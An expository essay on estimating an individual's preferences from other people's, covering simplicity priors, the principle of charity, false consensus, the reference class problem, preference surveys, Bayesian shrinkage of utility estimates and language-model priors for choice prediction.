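Armstrong and Mindermann cite Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among others, for the view that human values are complex, so that a full description of everything a person cares about would be very long. An observer who accepts this view has a reason not to use a prior that strongly favours short utility functions, at least if the functions are meant to cover every possible outcome.

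Complex values also count against theories that impose one simple rule, such as linearity, on everything. But a complicated function can be simple over a limited range. Anna can use money for many purposes, yet if her utility for it changes smoothly, a small enough part of the curve will look almost straight. The students in Rotterdam presumably cared about as many things as anyone else, and their utility for small sums was still roughly linear. So the complexity of human values is little evidence against a simple theory of how someone values 50 dollars.

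How simple a theory can be also depends on what we intend to do with it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies agents that pursue a stand-in for the true objective, and measures in bits how much information the stand-in carries about that objective. Unless it carries an astronomical number of bits, a sufficiently capable agent does worse by maximising the stand-in than by acting without any information about the objective. But if the agent's abilities are limited enough, some stand-in improves on present performance, however few bits it carries. Similarly, "Anna likes money" may be good enough for choosing between two savings accounts, but not for planning the rest of her life.

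Even a complete description of Anna's values could be short in the right language. If the language had a word for typical human preferences, we could write "typical, but unusually fond of her street" and save nearly all of the space. We could also choose the length of each description to match how common the preference is. A preference that a quarter of people have would take 2 bits and one that 1 in 1,024 people have would take 10, so their weights, 2^(−2) and 2^(−10), would equal the base rates. If we took those base rates from surveys, the simplicity prior would be a prior based on human psychology. As Sterkenburg notes, description lengths and probability distributions correspond in this way in general, so calling a hypothesis simple is always relative to a choice of lengths.

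## What justifies expecting one person's preferences to resemble other people's?

Other people's preferences are evidence about Anna's only if we have some reason to think she resembles them. Economists, philosophers and psychologists have given very different reasons. Most are claims about what causes preferences, but one influential view is that being like us is part of what it means to have desires.

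### Same causes, same preferences

The economist John Harsanyi wanted to compare how much different people gain or lose from a policy. Utility functions alone don't allow such comparisons, so he proposed that an observer imagine living another person's life, with that person's body, upbringing and tastes. He supported this with what he called the similarity postulate, roughly that two people with the same biology and history would have the same preferences.

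It is hard to deny that someone with the same biology and history as Anna would have the same preferences, unless preferences depend partly on pure chance. But nobody else has her biology and history, so an observer needs the stronger claim that people with similar biology and histories usually have similar preferences.

The more similar two people are, the more we can learn about one from the other's preferences. Suppose a person's certainty equivalent for an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars is the sum of many small, independent influences of equal size. If half of the influences that vary between people are the same for Anna and her colleague Berit, their certainty equivalents have a correlation of 0.5. If the standard deviation in their city is 10 dollars, learning Berit's certainty equivalent reduces the standard deviation of our estimate for Anna only to about 8.70 dollars. If they shared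 nine tenths of these influences, it would fall to about 4.40 dollars. Influences that are the same for everybody, such as the need to eat, affect the average but not the differences between people.

The stronger claim also has exceptions, since a single difference sometimes matters more than all the similarities. Two sisters may be alike in almost every way, but if one is allergic to nuts, they will disagree sharply about a walnut cake.

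Harsanyi went further and supposed that all observers who imagined other lives in this way would rank those lives alike. Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, builds on Harsanyi's approach but finds several flaws in it, and calls this ranking "supposedly" common. We don't need a common ranking to guess Anna's preferences, since we are not comparing her gains with anyone else's.

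### The principle of charity

For some philosophers, likeness is a condition for attributing desires to a person. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, but nothing about his mind. What makes it true that Karl wants one thing rather than another? As we have seen, behaviour and simplicity may not be enough to settle this. Lewis thinks the answer depends on several principles that any description of Karl's mind must roughly satisfy, and two of them concern desires most directly:

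- The Rationalization Principle: Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, so that his actions maximise his expected utility.
- The Principle of Charity: Karl should believe what he ought to believe and desire what he ought to desire, as far as we can judge.

In a crude version of charity, Karl has the same desires as we do. Lewis suggests a version that allows for differences in circumstances. It requires that a single set of basic values would produce approximately our desires when combined with our beliefs, and approximately Karl's desires when combined with his. Even this is only an approximation, because Karl's training may have changed his basic values, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

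Lewis quotes Donald Davidson, who wrote that we try to find a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that we can't start by knowing in detail what a speaker believes, so we must work out her beliefs and the meanings of her words together. He compares this with decision theory, where a choice depends on both probabilities and utilities. Anna might refuse a bet because she dislikes losing or because she thinks the coin is biased. If we charitably assume that she believes, as we do, that the coin is fair, we can infer more about her desires from her refusal.

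Charity also rules out the strange explanations of Anna's behaviour that simplicity could not. We don't want less money for its own sake, and nothing in her history would have given her that desire, so we should not describe her as wanting less money and always choosing badly.

### Is charity evidence about Anna?

Lewis says he is asking how the physical facts about Karl determine what Karl wants, not how we could find out what he wants. He also divides our common-sense theory of people into a definition and an empirical claim. The definition is that a set of states counts as someone's beliefs and desires only if it more or less fits the theory's principles. The empirical claim is that nearly every human being has such states.

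The definition can't help us predict what Anna will do. If two observers agree about all her future choices, they can use it to decide whether to describe her as wanting money. But if they disagree about whether she will accept tomorrow's bet, they need to know how people behave, which the meaning of "desire" can't tell them. The definition also has to allow for unusual tastes, or we would have to say that a man who eats raw eel with every sign of pleasure actually hates it. We would need a survey to find out how many such people there are.

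The empirical claim does give us evidence about Anna. People's behaviour might have turned out not to fit any goals we could understand. Since nearly everyone's does, hers probably does too, and we can expect her to avoid injury and collect her wages. But this evidence comes from observing people, and it would be just as good if charity were not part of the definition.

Some philosophers reject the definition as well. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argues against Davidson that we don't need charity to attribute beliefs. If we did, he says, traditional doubts about whether we know anything of the external world or other minds could not even arise, which he thinks is absurd. His argument is about beliefs, but charity about desires seems at least as easy to doubt, since readers of novels easily understand characters who want terrible things.

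Even if we accept Lewis's principles, they may not tell us whether Anna's loss aversion is a preference or a mistake. Rationalization favours calling it a preference, because that would make her refusal the right choice. Charity favours calling it a mistake if we think small losses should not matter more than equal gains. Lewis accepts that conflicts between principles can leave a person's desires partly indeterminate, and gives the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example.

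In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis gives other people a larger role. He compares Karl with a defective pocket calculator. We say that one of the calculator's electrical states stores a certain number because it does so in other calculators of the same model, even if the defect prevents it from working normally in this one. Similarly, Karl might desire fame because he is in a state that works as a desire for fame in most members of his kind, even though his own behaviour, taken alone, would not suggest it. On this view, facts about other people are evidence about what Karl wants and also partly determine it.

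However, Lewis admits it may be unclear which group is Karl's kind, which can make Karl's desires indeterminate too. He also says human brains might turn out to differ so much from one another that Karl's kind includes no other actual person. How far we can interpret Anna by looking at others therefore depends on how similar human beings are.

### What evolution predicts

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex adaptations must be nearly universal within a species. An eye, for example, depends on many genes working together, and sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation. Suppose a complex mental mechanism requires the right versions of 20 genes. If a child had an independent 50% chance of getting each one, only about one child in a million would get all 20. With a 99% chance for each, about 82% of children would. So complex mechanisms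 can evolve by natural selection only from genes that almost everyone has.

This gives us good reason to expect Anna to have the same basic mechanisms for hunger, pain, fear and attachment as other people. It is much weaker evidence about how strong her fears are or what she is attached to. How heavily people weigh losses could vary as height does, through many small genetic differences that leave the basic mechanism intact. And a mechanism that makes everyone fond of familiar places will make people fond of different streets, depending on where they live.

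Evolution may also explain why people care about so many things besides having descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent who can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. Her probability of surviving long enough to reproduce is p if she accepts and q if she rejects. She sees a noisy signal about each probability, and has to use the same rule to turn both signals into estimates. Reproducing has a utility of 1, failing to reproduce has a utility of 0, and the act of eating has an additional utility of y. She therefore eats when

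y + (her estimate of p) − (her estimate of q) > 0.

To reproduce as often as possible, she should eat whenever p is greater than q. If she processed her signals perfectly, the best value of y would be zero, and she would eat only because she understood that eating would help her have descendants. If she makes mistakes, a nonzero value is generally better.

Suppose that eating would raise her chance of success from 70% to 75%. She correctly estimates p, her chance if she eats, but underrates the danger of famine, so she thinks q, her chance if she doesn't, is 78%. She goes hungry if y, the value she places on eating itself, is zero, but eats if it is 0.05. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that natural selection can easily strengthen an animal's taste for carrots, which makes up for the animal not knowing what vitamin A does. Building in that knowledge would be much harder. For the same reason,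 people who enjoy sex and know how courtship leads to it don't need a separate desire for courtship.

Samuelson and Swinkels also explain why tempting options can affect people who don't take them. They suggest that it may be useful for an agent to feel worse when there is a steak in front of her that she doesn't eat, because this encourages her to eat available food without making her too eager to go on a dangerous hunt. Her utility then depends on which options she has as well as on what she eats, and the usual kind of utility function would leave out the effect of the options.

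We can therefore expect people to value food, sex and safety for their own sake, and to be vulnerable to temptation. We can't infer from the model whether Anna's utility for money is concave, or how concave it is. The model also doesn't imply that everyone has exactly the same value of y. If the best value is 0.05, someone with a value of 0.06 would choose differently only when the options seemed nearly equal to her, so natural selection would do little to remove such differences.

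These arguments add little to our confidence that Anna likes food, because we already knew that people do, and Samuelson and Swinkels built their model to explain familiar preferences. But evolutionary arguments can help us judge how far a finding is likely to generalize. Even if we have only asked students in Rotterdam, we can safely assume that Norwegian nurses also like food and want to avoid injury, but it is less safe to assume that they give losses exactly twice the weight of gains.

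### One's own preference as evidence

An observer always knows at least one person, himself. If he would refuse Anna's bet, is that a reason to think she would too?

Psychologists once regarded it as a mistake to infer other people's preferences from one's own. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave 320 Stanford students one of four stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, a man asks a shopper to let a supermarket use a film of her praising it in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each action, and then said what they would do themselves. Those who would agree to appear in the commercial thought, on average, that 76% of their peers would agree. Those who would refuse thought 57% would agree. Across all four stories, students who preferred the first action estimated, on average,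 that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, and the others estimated 48.5%.

Both groups were estimating the same percentage, so at least one must have been wrong, but this doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that people are right to treat their own choice as evidence about others (reported in Krueger and Clement, 1994, *The Truly False Consensus Effect*).

Suppose a student knows nothing about the share s of people who would agree, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she would agree herself, she has observed one case. The probability of this observation is s, so by Bayes' rule the probability density of each value of s changes from 1 to 2s. The expected share is then

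∫₀¹ s × 2s ds = 2/3.

By the same reasoning, a student who would refuse should expect a share of 1/3. The two students' estimates would differ by 33 percentage points, almost twice the average gap of 17 points that Ross and colleagues found.

However, the students presumably knew something about their peers already. If a student's earlier knowledge is worth N cases, her own choice should create a gap of 1/(N + 1). (The uniform prior counts as two cases, one of each kind.) A gap of 17 points is appropriate when N is about 5, which is equivalent to starting with the uniform prior and knowing what roughly three other people would do. That amount of knowledge doesn't seem unreasonable for an unfamiliar question about a television commercial.

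By the same calculation, an observer who refuses Anna's bet, and knows nothing else about how people respond to such bets, should give a probability of 2/3 that she will refuse it. Unlike a counting prior that treats people as independent draws, this prior lets us learn something about the next person from each one we observe.

But the result depends on how finely we divide the possible responses. If we distinguish three responses instead of two and treat all the ways of dividing the population among them as equally likely, the probability that Anna responds as the observer does is 1/2. With ten responses, it is 2/11, or about 18%. These differences shrink as data accumulate, but they are large when we have only one case.

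Dawes's argument also implies that observers should count their own preference as one case, with the same weight as a stranger's. Krueger and Clement tested whether people follow this rule. They asked 122 students at Brown University whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and then what percentage of adults would agree. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than those who did not.

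To separate sensible inference from bias, Krueger and Clement also checked whether each student overestimated agreement more for statements they agreed with than for the others. On average they did, with a correlation of 0.16 between their own agreement and their error. Warning students about the bias, showing them the correct percentage after each estimate, or doing both did not significantly reduce the effect.

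In two further experiments, students gave their own answer more weight than another person's, and it still influenced them when they knew that 20 randomly chosen people had all given the same response. With a uniform prior, a student who agrees with those 20 should estimate that 22/23 of people (96%) would give that response, and one who disagrees should estimate 21/23 (91%), a difference of only about 4 points. People are therefore right to use their own preferences as evidence, but they tend to keep relying on them when they have much better evidence.

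Some false consensus arises instead because people interpret the same question differently. According to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), the effect is larger for questions that are more open to interpretation. Someone who likes parties may be thinking of dinner with six friends, while someone who doesn't may be thinking of a crowded nightclub. An observer should therefore check that Anna understands the bet as he does before generalizing from his own response. Another possible explanation is that people call their choices common to look normal. If so, the effect should be larger when people state their own choice first, but FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* reports that a 1985 meta-analysis found no evidence of this.

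### The reference class problem

Dawes's calculation treats the observer and Anna as random members of the same population. But Anna belongs to many populations. She is a nurse, a gambler's daughter and a Norwegian. Suppose that two thirds of the people in her city have clearly concave utility for money, as do 80% of its nurses, 50% of its gamblers' daughters and 75% of its Norwegians. Which of these figures should we use for Anna?

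We can't just choose the narrowest group that includes Anna, because Norwegians, nurses and people whose fathers gambled are overlapping groups, and none contains the others. We could look only at Norwegian nurses whose fathers gambled, but there may be very few of them. If we add enough details, the group will contain only Anna, and we will have no data about it. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the reference class problem.

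Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that it affects every account of what probability is:

- If a probability is a frequency, it has to be a frequency within some group.
- If it is the tendency of a situation to produce a result, we have to decide which features define the situation, and Anna's job and her childhood are both features of hers.
- If it comes from counting equally possible cases, it depends on how we list the cases.
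- If it is a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, it depends on which evidence we include.
- If it is a person's degree of belief, we can avoid the problem only by letting people believe whatever they like. As soon as we require their beliefs to match known frequencies, we have to say which frequencies.

*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) accepts Hájek's argument and says the real question is which objective considerations should constrain our degrees of belief. Hájek concludes that probabilities are always relative to some condition. On this view, the figures for nurses and gamblers' daughters, 80% and 50%, don't contradict each other because they are relative to different conditions, but anyone predicting what Anna will do still needs a single number.

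In practice, we can often do better by combining several groups than by choosing one. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) discuss a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if we treat him as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian.

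If we take these figures literally, together they imply that Alfred paid. Nine of the 10 people who paid were Scouts, so only one was not. Two Canadians paid, so at least one of them was a Scout, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout.

Base rates rarely settle a question like this, but we can still combine them. The odds of clearly concave utility are 2 to 1 in Anna's city as a whole, 4 to 1 for nurses, 1 to 1 for gamblers' daughters and 3 to 1 for Norwegians. Being a nurse therefore multiplies the odds by 2, being a gambler's daughter by 1/2 and being Norwegian by 1.5:

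2 × 2 × 1/2 × 1.5 = 3

The combined odds are 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. This assumes that the three traits are independent, both among people with clearly concave utility and among everyone else, which might be false. Perhaps gamblers' daughters who become nurses do so because they want a steady income, in which case they may be unusually averse to risk.

Data about the narrow group can correct such errors, if we don't rely too heavily on a small sample. Suppose a survey includes four Norwegian nurses whose fathers gambled, and only one of the nurses has clearly concave utility. If we give the 75% estimate the weight of 20 people, the new estimate is (15 + 1)/(20 + 4), or 67%. The right weight depends on how much small groups usually differ from what the combined figures predict, and we can estimate this from other small groups.

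Roth and Tolbert show that the problem becomes easier when we make predictions about many people. Suppose two statistical models both give the right average for nurses, for Norwegians and for every other group that we have checked, but there are 1,000 people for whom one model predicts an 80% chance of concave utility and the other predicts 50%. We can treat those 1,000 people as a new group and count how many have concave utility. At least one model must be wrong about this group. If the count is 600, both are wrong, and we can correct them. We can repeat this process until the models seldom disagree by much.

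This doesn't give us a single correct probability for Anna. If 600 of the 1,000 people have clearly concave utility, a prediction of 60% is right on average. But another trait might divide them into two groups of 500, one in which nearly everyone has clearly concave utility and one in which most people don't. Anna would belong to one of these groups, and 60% would be a poor estimate for either.

An observer can also go wrong by ignoring a visible trait that is more informative. Roth and Tolbert retell a story by John Hope Franklin, a black historian who belonged to the Cosmos Club in Washington. A white woman there handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most attendants were black and few members were, but all the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have seen that he was not an attendant. Similarly, if we know that Anna plays poker for high stakes every weekend, we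 should give much less weight to what most nurses or Norwegians prefer.

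## How much do measured base rates tell us about one person?

Suppose an observer has decided which population to use for Anna, and researchers have measured its members' preferences. What he can conclude about her depends on how much those preferences vary, as well as on which are typical.

The students in Rotterdam showed loss aversion, counting losses about twice as much as gains. A person with otherwise linear utility refuses Anna's bet to lose 100 dollars or win 110 if they count losses more than 1.1 times as much as gains. Suppose this factor follows a bell curve with an average of 2. If its standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) is 0.5, about 96% of people should refuse. If it is 1, only 82% should. The Rotterdam students faced a bet with the same ratio of gain to loss, and 88% refused, which would fit a standard deviation of just under 0.8 if nobody answered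 by mistake. An observer who knows only the average can't tell which of these base rates to apply to Anna.

### Variation within and between countries

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the Global Preference Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. The survey measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfair treatment). Falk and colleagues used experiments to select the questions, and adjusted the sums of money in them to make answers comparable across countries.

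Measured preferences differ substantially between countries, and even more among people in the same country. This limits what we can learn from Anna's nationality. The variance of a preference, which is the square of its standard deviation, has a part between countries and a part within them, and the two add up to the total. If the part within countries is larger, nationality accounts for less than half of the variance. Knowing Anna's nationality then reduces the standard deviation of our prediction error by less than 30%, because the square root of one half is about 0.71. If nationality accounted for a tenth of the variance, the reduction would be about 5%.

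Age, gender and cognitive ability also predict preferences, but some of these relationships differ between countries. A gap between men and women in one country may therefore be a poor guide to the gap in another. Still, Falk, Becker and colleagues report in *The Nature and Predictive Power of Preferences* that people's answers about their preferences predict saving, schooling, work and health choices around the world.

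However, the survey doesn't measure how curved anyone's utility function is. *Towards a representative social cost of carbon* (2024) points out that it provides indices of risk-taking and patience, not rates of risk aversion or time preference. An index might show that Anna is more cautious than three quarters of Norwegians, but to predict which sure sum she would accept instead of an even chance of 0 or 100 dollars, we would need to convert the index into a utility function. The lack of real money in the survey seems to be a smaller problem, since answers to its simple questions correlate well with more careful measurements, including experiments.

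### How much people care about a stranger's payoff

Researchers can estimate a utility function more directly by watching someone make many choices. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, did this with 73 undergraduates who played online in groups of four to eight. In each round, one player chose between two ways of paying herself and another player. For example, she might choose either 5 points for herself and 2 for him, or 4 points each. Each of the four payoffs was a random whole number from 1 to 5. The other player predicted her choice and then saw it, but had no say in it, which is why economists call this a dictator game. The players took turns in the two roles and gave about 120 responses each.

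The researchers compared 526 possible utility functions, which they built by switching 17 features on or off. Some of the functions included envy, for instance, and some judged payoffs against a reference point. The comparison rewarded a close fit and penalised every additional adjustable number. The best function had seven such numbers:

U = s × (own gain)^a + k × (other's gain)^b − e × (shortfall)^c − g × (lead)^c

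Each player's gain is the difference between what they would get from this option and from the alternative. The shortfall is how far the chooser would end up behind the other player, and the lead is how far she would end up ahead. The weights s, k, e and g measure self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt, while a, b and c control how quickly each term grows. Six well-known functions from earlier research did much worse, and the best of them ranked 255th.

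Because the players also made predictions, Stanley and colleagues could estimate what they expected of one another before they had seen any choices.

| Weight | Choosers' average | Standard deviation among choosers | Average initial expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Altruism | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Envy | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Guilt | 0.26 | 0.41 | −0.04 |

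The players correctly expected self-interest to matter most, although they underestimated it. They wrongly expected people to mind being behind (envy) more than being ahead (guilt), when 68% of choosers minded being ahead more. Choosers may have been unusually considerate because they knew they might meet the same player again. An observer who bases a psychological prior on his own impressions of people could easily make the players' mistake, which is a good reason to prefer measurements.

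The correlations between the players' own preferences and what they expected of others were weak, with none larger than about 0.2. The study therefore provides no support for a false consensus effect, though noise in the estimates could hide a weak one.

Stanley and colleagues report that people weighted their own payoff about nine times as much as the other player's. That figure is a poor guide to any one person, because it is the average ratio for only the 30 participants left after the researchers excluded people with negative weights. A third of the choosers had a negative weight for altruism, meaning they preferred the other player to get less, and 11% had a negative weight for self-interest.

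An average of ratios is also sensitive to a few extreme cases. Someone with weights of 0.9 and 0.01 has a ratio of 90. On average, the same 30 people put 75.5% of their combined weight on their own payoff, a ratio of only about 3 to 1. Dividing the average self-interest of all 73 choosers by their average altruism gives about 14 to 1.

Even if a person's weights have a ratio of nine, that ratio applies only to differences of one point. On average, the value of a player's own gains grew less than proportionally, with an exponent of 0.83, while that of the other player's gains grew more than proportionally, with an exponent of 1.34. With those exponents, a gain of four points for herself would matter to her only about 4.4 times as much as the same gain for the other player.

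### Combining a population with a person's own choices

An observer who has seen a survey of Anna's population and a few of her own choices has to decide how much weight to give each. Suppose he wants to estimate her coefficient of relative risk aversion, which describes how sharply her utility for wealth curves. It is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility, and higher for more cautious people. In her population, the coefficient follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimate from Anna's own choices is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.6.

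Let θ be her true coefficient, μ the population mean and τ the population's standard deviation. Let x be the estimate from her choices and s its standard error. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ is proportional to the prior times the likelihood:

exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(x − θ)² / 2s²)

The product of two bell curves is another bell curve. To find its peak, we set the derivative of the combined exponent to zero:

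(μ − θ) / τ² + (x − θ) / s² = 0

Solving for θ gives a weighted average of the population mean and Anna's own estimate:

θ = (1 − w) × μ + w × x, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The standard deviation of the new curve is τ × s / √(τ² + s²), which is always smaller than both τ and s.

In the example, w is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. The combined estimate is 0.7 + 0.31 × 0.8 = 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.33. The observer moves less than a third of the way from the population mean to Anna's own estimate because her few choices are less informative than the survey. If she made four times as many choices of the same kind, the standard error of her own estimate would halve to 0.3 and its weight would rise to 0.64.

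Suppose Anna has an even chance of ending up with a total wealth of 50,000 or 100,000 dollars. If her coefficient of relative risk aversion is 0.7, she would consider this gamble as good as having 72,000 dollars for certain. The equivalent amount is 70,900 dollars at 0.95 and 68,600 dollars at 1.5. An adviser who relied only on her own choices (1.5) would therefore value the gamble at 2,300 dollars less than one who used the combined estimate (0.95).

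The formula requires the standard deviation of people's true preferences, which is smaller than the standard deviation of survey estimates. If researchers asked everyone in Anna's population the same few questions, the estimates would have a variance of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.72. An observer who used 0.72 in place of 0.4 would give Anna's estimate a weight of 0.59 and conclude that her coefficient is 1.17. To avoid this mistake, statisticians use hierarchical models, which estimate the population's mean, its true spread and each person's preferences together.

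Errors in individual estimates can be large. To check their estimates, Stanley and colleagues simulated 73 choosers with known preferences, had each make 60 choices, and tried to recover the preferences from those choices. The correlation between true and recovered values was 0.86 for altruism and 0.83 for self-interest, but only 0.60 for guilt and 0.37 for the exponent on envy and guilt. In another simulation, based on the real participants' estimates, the estimate of the group's average guilt was almost exactly right. So a study can measure a group's average guilt well even if its estimates for individual members are unreliable.

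### Patients' utilities

The idea of learning a prior from other people's utility functions is at least 25 years old. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller, 2013), written around 2000, applied it to women deciding whether to have a prenatal test for Down's syndrome. Both available tests carried a risk of miscarriage, and the riskier one was more accurate and gave an earlier result. To recommend the best choice, a doctor had to know how a woman felt about each combination of test, diagnosis, pregnancy loss, knowledge and future pregnancy. There were 108 combinations, or 66 without the very unlikely ones. At the usual speed of about ten an hour, asking about all 66 would take more than six hours.

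Chajewska and Koller treated a woman's utilities as a random draw from a distribution, which they estimated from other women's answers. Their model divides the population into groups. Within each group, utilities follow a bell curve in many dimensions, which also describes how the utilities of different outcomes are related. If women who are unusually upset by the thought of a miscarriage also tend to be unusually upset by the thought of not becoming pregnant again, the doctor can use a woman's answer about the first outcome to estimate her utility for the second before asking about it. Within a group, the best estimate is the many-dimensional version of the weighted average above, since it balances closeness to the woman's own answers against closeness to the group's mean.

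The researchers fitted the model to interviews with 51 women, who had each given utilities for 22 outcomes. Three groups fitted the data better than one or two. The groups also seemed to combine the attributes in different ways. This finding is doubtful, because when the researchers generated artificial data from two groups, samples of 10 to 100 people always seemed to show groups with different structures, whether or not the structures really differed. The researchers acknowledge that their dataset was too small to reveal the true structure of the population's utilities.

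In another test on artificial data, estimates that used information about the population were closer to the truth than estimates from a person's own answers alone. This shows that the method works when the model of the population has the right form, as the test's design guaranteed. It doesn't show whether the method also improves estimates for real patients, which is harder to test because nobody knows their true utilities.

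Each woman interviewed stated her utilities in two ways, by choosing between gambles and by marking a scale. These methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller built a separate model for each. For the same reason, an observer shouldn't combine a population mean from one method with a personal estimate from the other.

### Distinct types and wrong populations

The weighting formula assumes that preferences follow a single bell curve, which can be seriously misleading if people fall into distinct types. Suppose 80% of people have a coefficient of 0.5 and the other 20% have 1.5. The mean is still 0.7 and the standard deviation is still 0.4, so the formula again gives Anna a coefficient of 0.95, even though nobody in this population has a coefficient near that.

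Comparing the two types directly gives the right answer. An estimate of 1.5 with a standard error of 0.6 is about four times as likely if Anna's true coefficient is 1.5 as if it is 0.5. The prior odds were 1 to 4, so the two types are now equally likely. Advice that suits someone with a coefficient of 0.95 might not suit Anna, whichever type she is.

People's utility functions may differ in form as well as in the value of one parameter. When Stanley and colleagues allowed two utility functions instead of one, the second, which compares each payoff with a reference point of 3, described 37 of the 73 participants better than the function that fit best overall. But that best overall function alone achieved about 95% of the possible improvement over random guessing. Knowing which function fits Anna better would therefore improve our predictions of her choices only slightly in games like these,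 even if it changed our explanation of them.

Using base rates from the wrong population causes a different kind of error. Suppose the survey covered students, but Anna is a nurse, and nurses' coefficients have a mean of 1.2 and the same standard deviation. The right estimate is then 1.29, not 0.95. In general, the error in the estimate is 1 − w times the error in the mean, and here 1 − w is 69%. The error is therefore largest when we have little evidence about the person herself.

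Chajewska and Koller mention evidence that people who have lived through a health outcome tend to give it a higher utility than people who only imagine it. A survey of healthy people could therefore overstate how much a patient minds her condition, even if the respondents matched her in age, sex, income and nationality.

We can reduce the damage by giving the population a wider spread than the survey found, which increases the weight on Anna's own choices. Stanley and colleagues tested the effect of a prior's width in a simulation where observers often started with a wrong idea of how altruistic someone was. When the choosers were erratic, the correlation between true and inferred altruism in the last few of 24 rounds was 0.80 for the most confident observers and 0.84 for the least confident. When the choosers were consistent, confidence made less difference, and all the correlations were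 between 0.93 and 0.95.

### Testing priors on real choices

A direct way to judge a prior is to use it to predict the choices of people whose data did not inform it. Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, did this with seven datasets of choices about travel, cars, beer and credit cards. Six came from surveys with hypothetical choices, and one recorded real trips in London. For each dataset, they set aside 100 people and tried to predict what those people would choose before seeing any of their choices.

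They assumed that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as price and travel time, and that people choose with Boltzmann rationality. A prior is then a distribution over the weights. They compared several:

- An uninformed prior centres every weight on zero. Someone is as likely to prefer a slow, expensive journey as a fast, cheap one.
- A population prior comes from a hierarchical model of between about 280 and 1,200 other people who faced the same choices.
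- A language-model prior comes from Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The researchers describe the task and ask, for example, how many francs a traveller would pay to save an hour. They convert the answers into weights.

The last two also have a personal version that uses the individual's profile, which for a Swiss traveller includes age, income, the purpose of the trip and who pays the fare. The table shows the percentage of choices each prior predicted correctly, with our averages in the last row.

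| Choices | Uninformed | Language model | Language model with profile | Population | Population with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss intercity travel | 25.8 | 55.8 | 62.5 | 68.5 | 70.3 |
| Trips in London | 21.6 | 46.8 | 61.9 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
| New cars, US | 33.6 | 56.5 | 52.3 | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| New cars, China | 36.3 | 44.6 | 43.6 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Petrol or electric car, US | 48.5 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
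| Beer | 35.1 | 40.6 | 48.2 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Credit cards | 51.0 | 65.9 | 62.7 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| Average | 36.0 | 52.3 | 55.0 | 62.9 | 65.3 |

The uninformed prior, the closest of these to a counting prior, does very badly. For the Swiss and London trips, it does worse than picking an option at random. Under this prior, options with extreme attributes are likely to be someone's favourite, but many of them are just slow or expensive.

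Data about other people raise the average from 36% to 63%. Adding the individual's profile raises it by only another 2.5 percentage points, and the difference is less than 2 points on five of the seven collections. The exceptions are the London trips and beer. The London profiles record whether someone has a driving licence and whether the household owns a car, and the beer profiles include the kind of beer a person usually buys and at what price. These facts are closer to past behaviour, or to what a person is able to do, than to demographic data. The credit-card profiles contain only age, gender and income, and they improve on the population prior by 0.4 points.

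The language model's answers also seem to contain more information about people in general than about the individual. Without a profile, they raise the average accuracy to 52%. With profiles, its predictions are better for the Swiss and London trips and for beer, but slightly worse for the other four collections. The model may be giving too much weight to someone's age or income, although with 100 people per collection some of these differences could be due to chance.

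Arcanjo and colleagues also calculated how many people would need to be surveyed to match the language model. They scored the priors by log-loss, which depends on the probability given to the option the person chose and heavily penalises confident mistakes. By this measure, the language model with profiles matched a survey of about 6 to 40 people, depending on the collection. By the percentage of correct predictions, it matched a survey of about 6 people at most, except for beer, where it matched one of about 65. So a language model can be useful when no data exist, but a small survey soon does better.

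A model can predict more choices correctly and still give a lower typical probability to the options people chose. For Chinese car buyers, the language model with profiles predicted 43.6% of choices correctly, against 36.3% for the uninformed prior. But the typical probability it gave to the chosen car was slightly lower, at about 32% against 33%, because it was too confident when it was wrong. An observer who wants prior odds for Bayes' rule needs accurate probabilities as well as correct predictions.

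The plausible ranges that the language model gave around its answers were much too narrow. On the Swiss data, the researchers had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before estimates using them adjusted to people's choices as quickly as estimates using a prior with a fixed, wide spread. In the earlier example, dividing the population's standard deviation of 0.4 by 16 would reduce the weight on Anna's own estimate from 31% to 0.2%, so her choices would move the observer's estimate only from 0.700 to 0.701.

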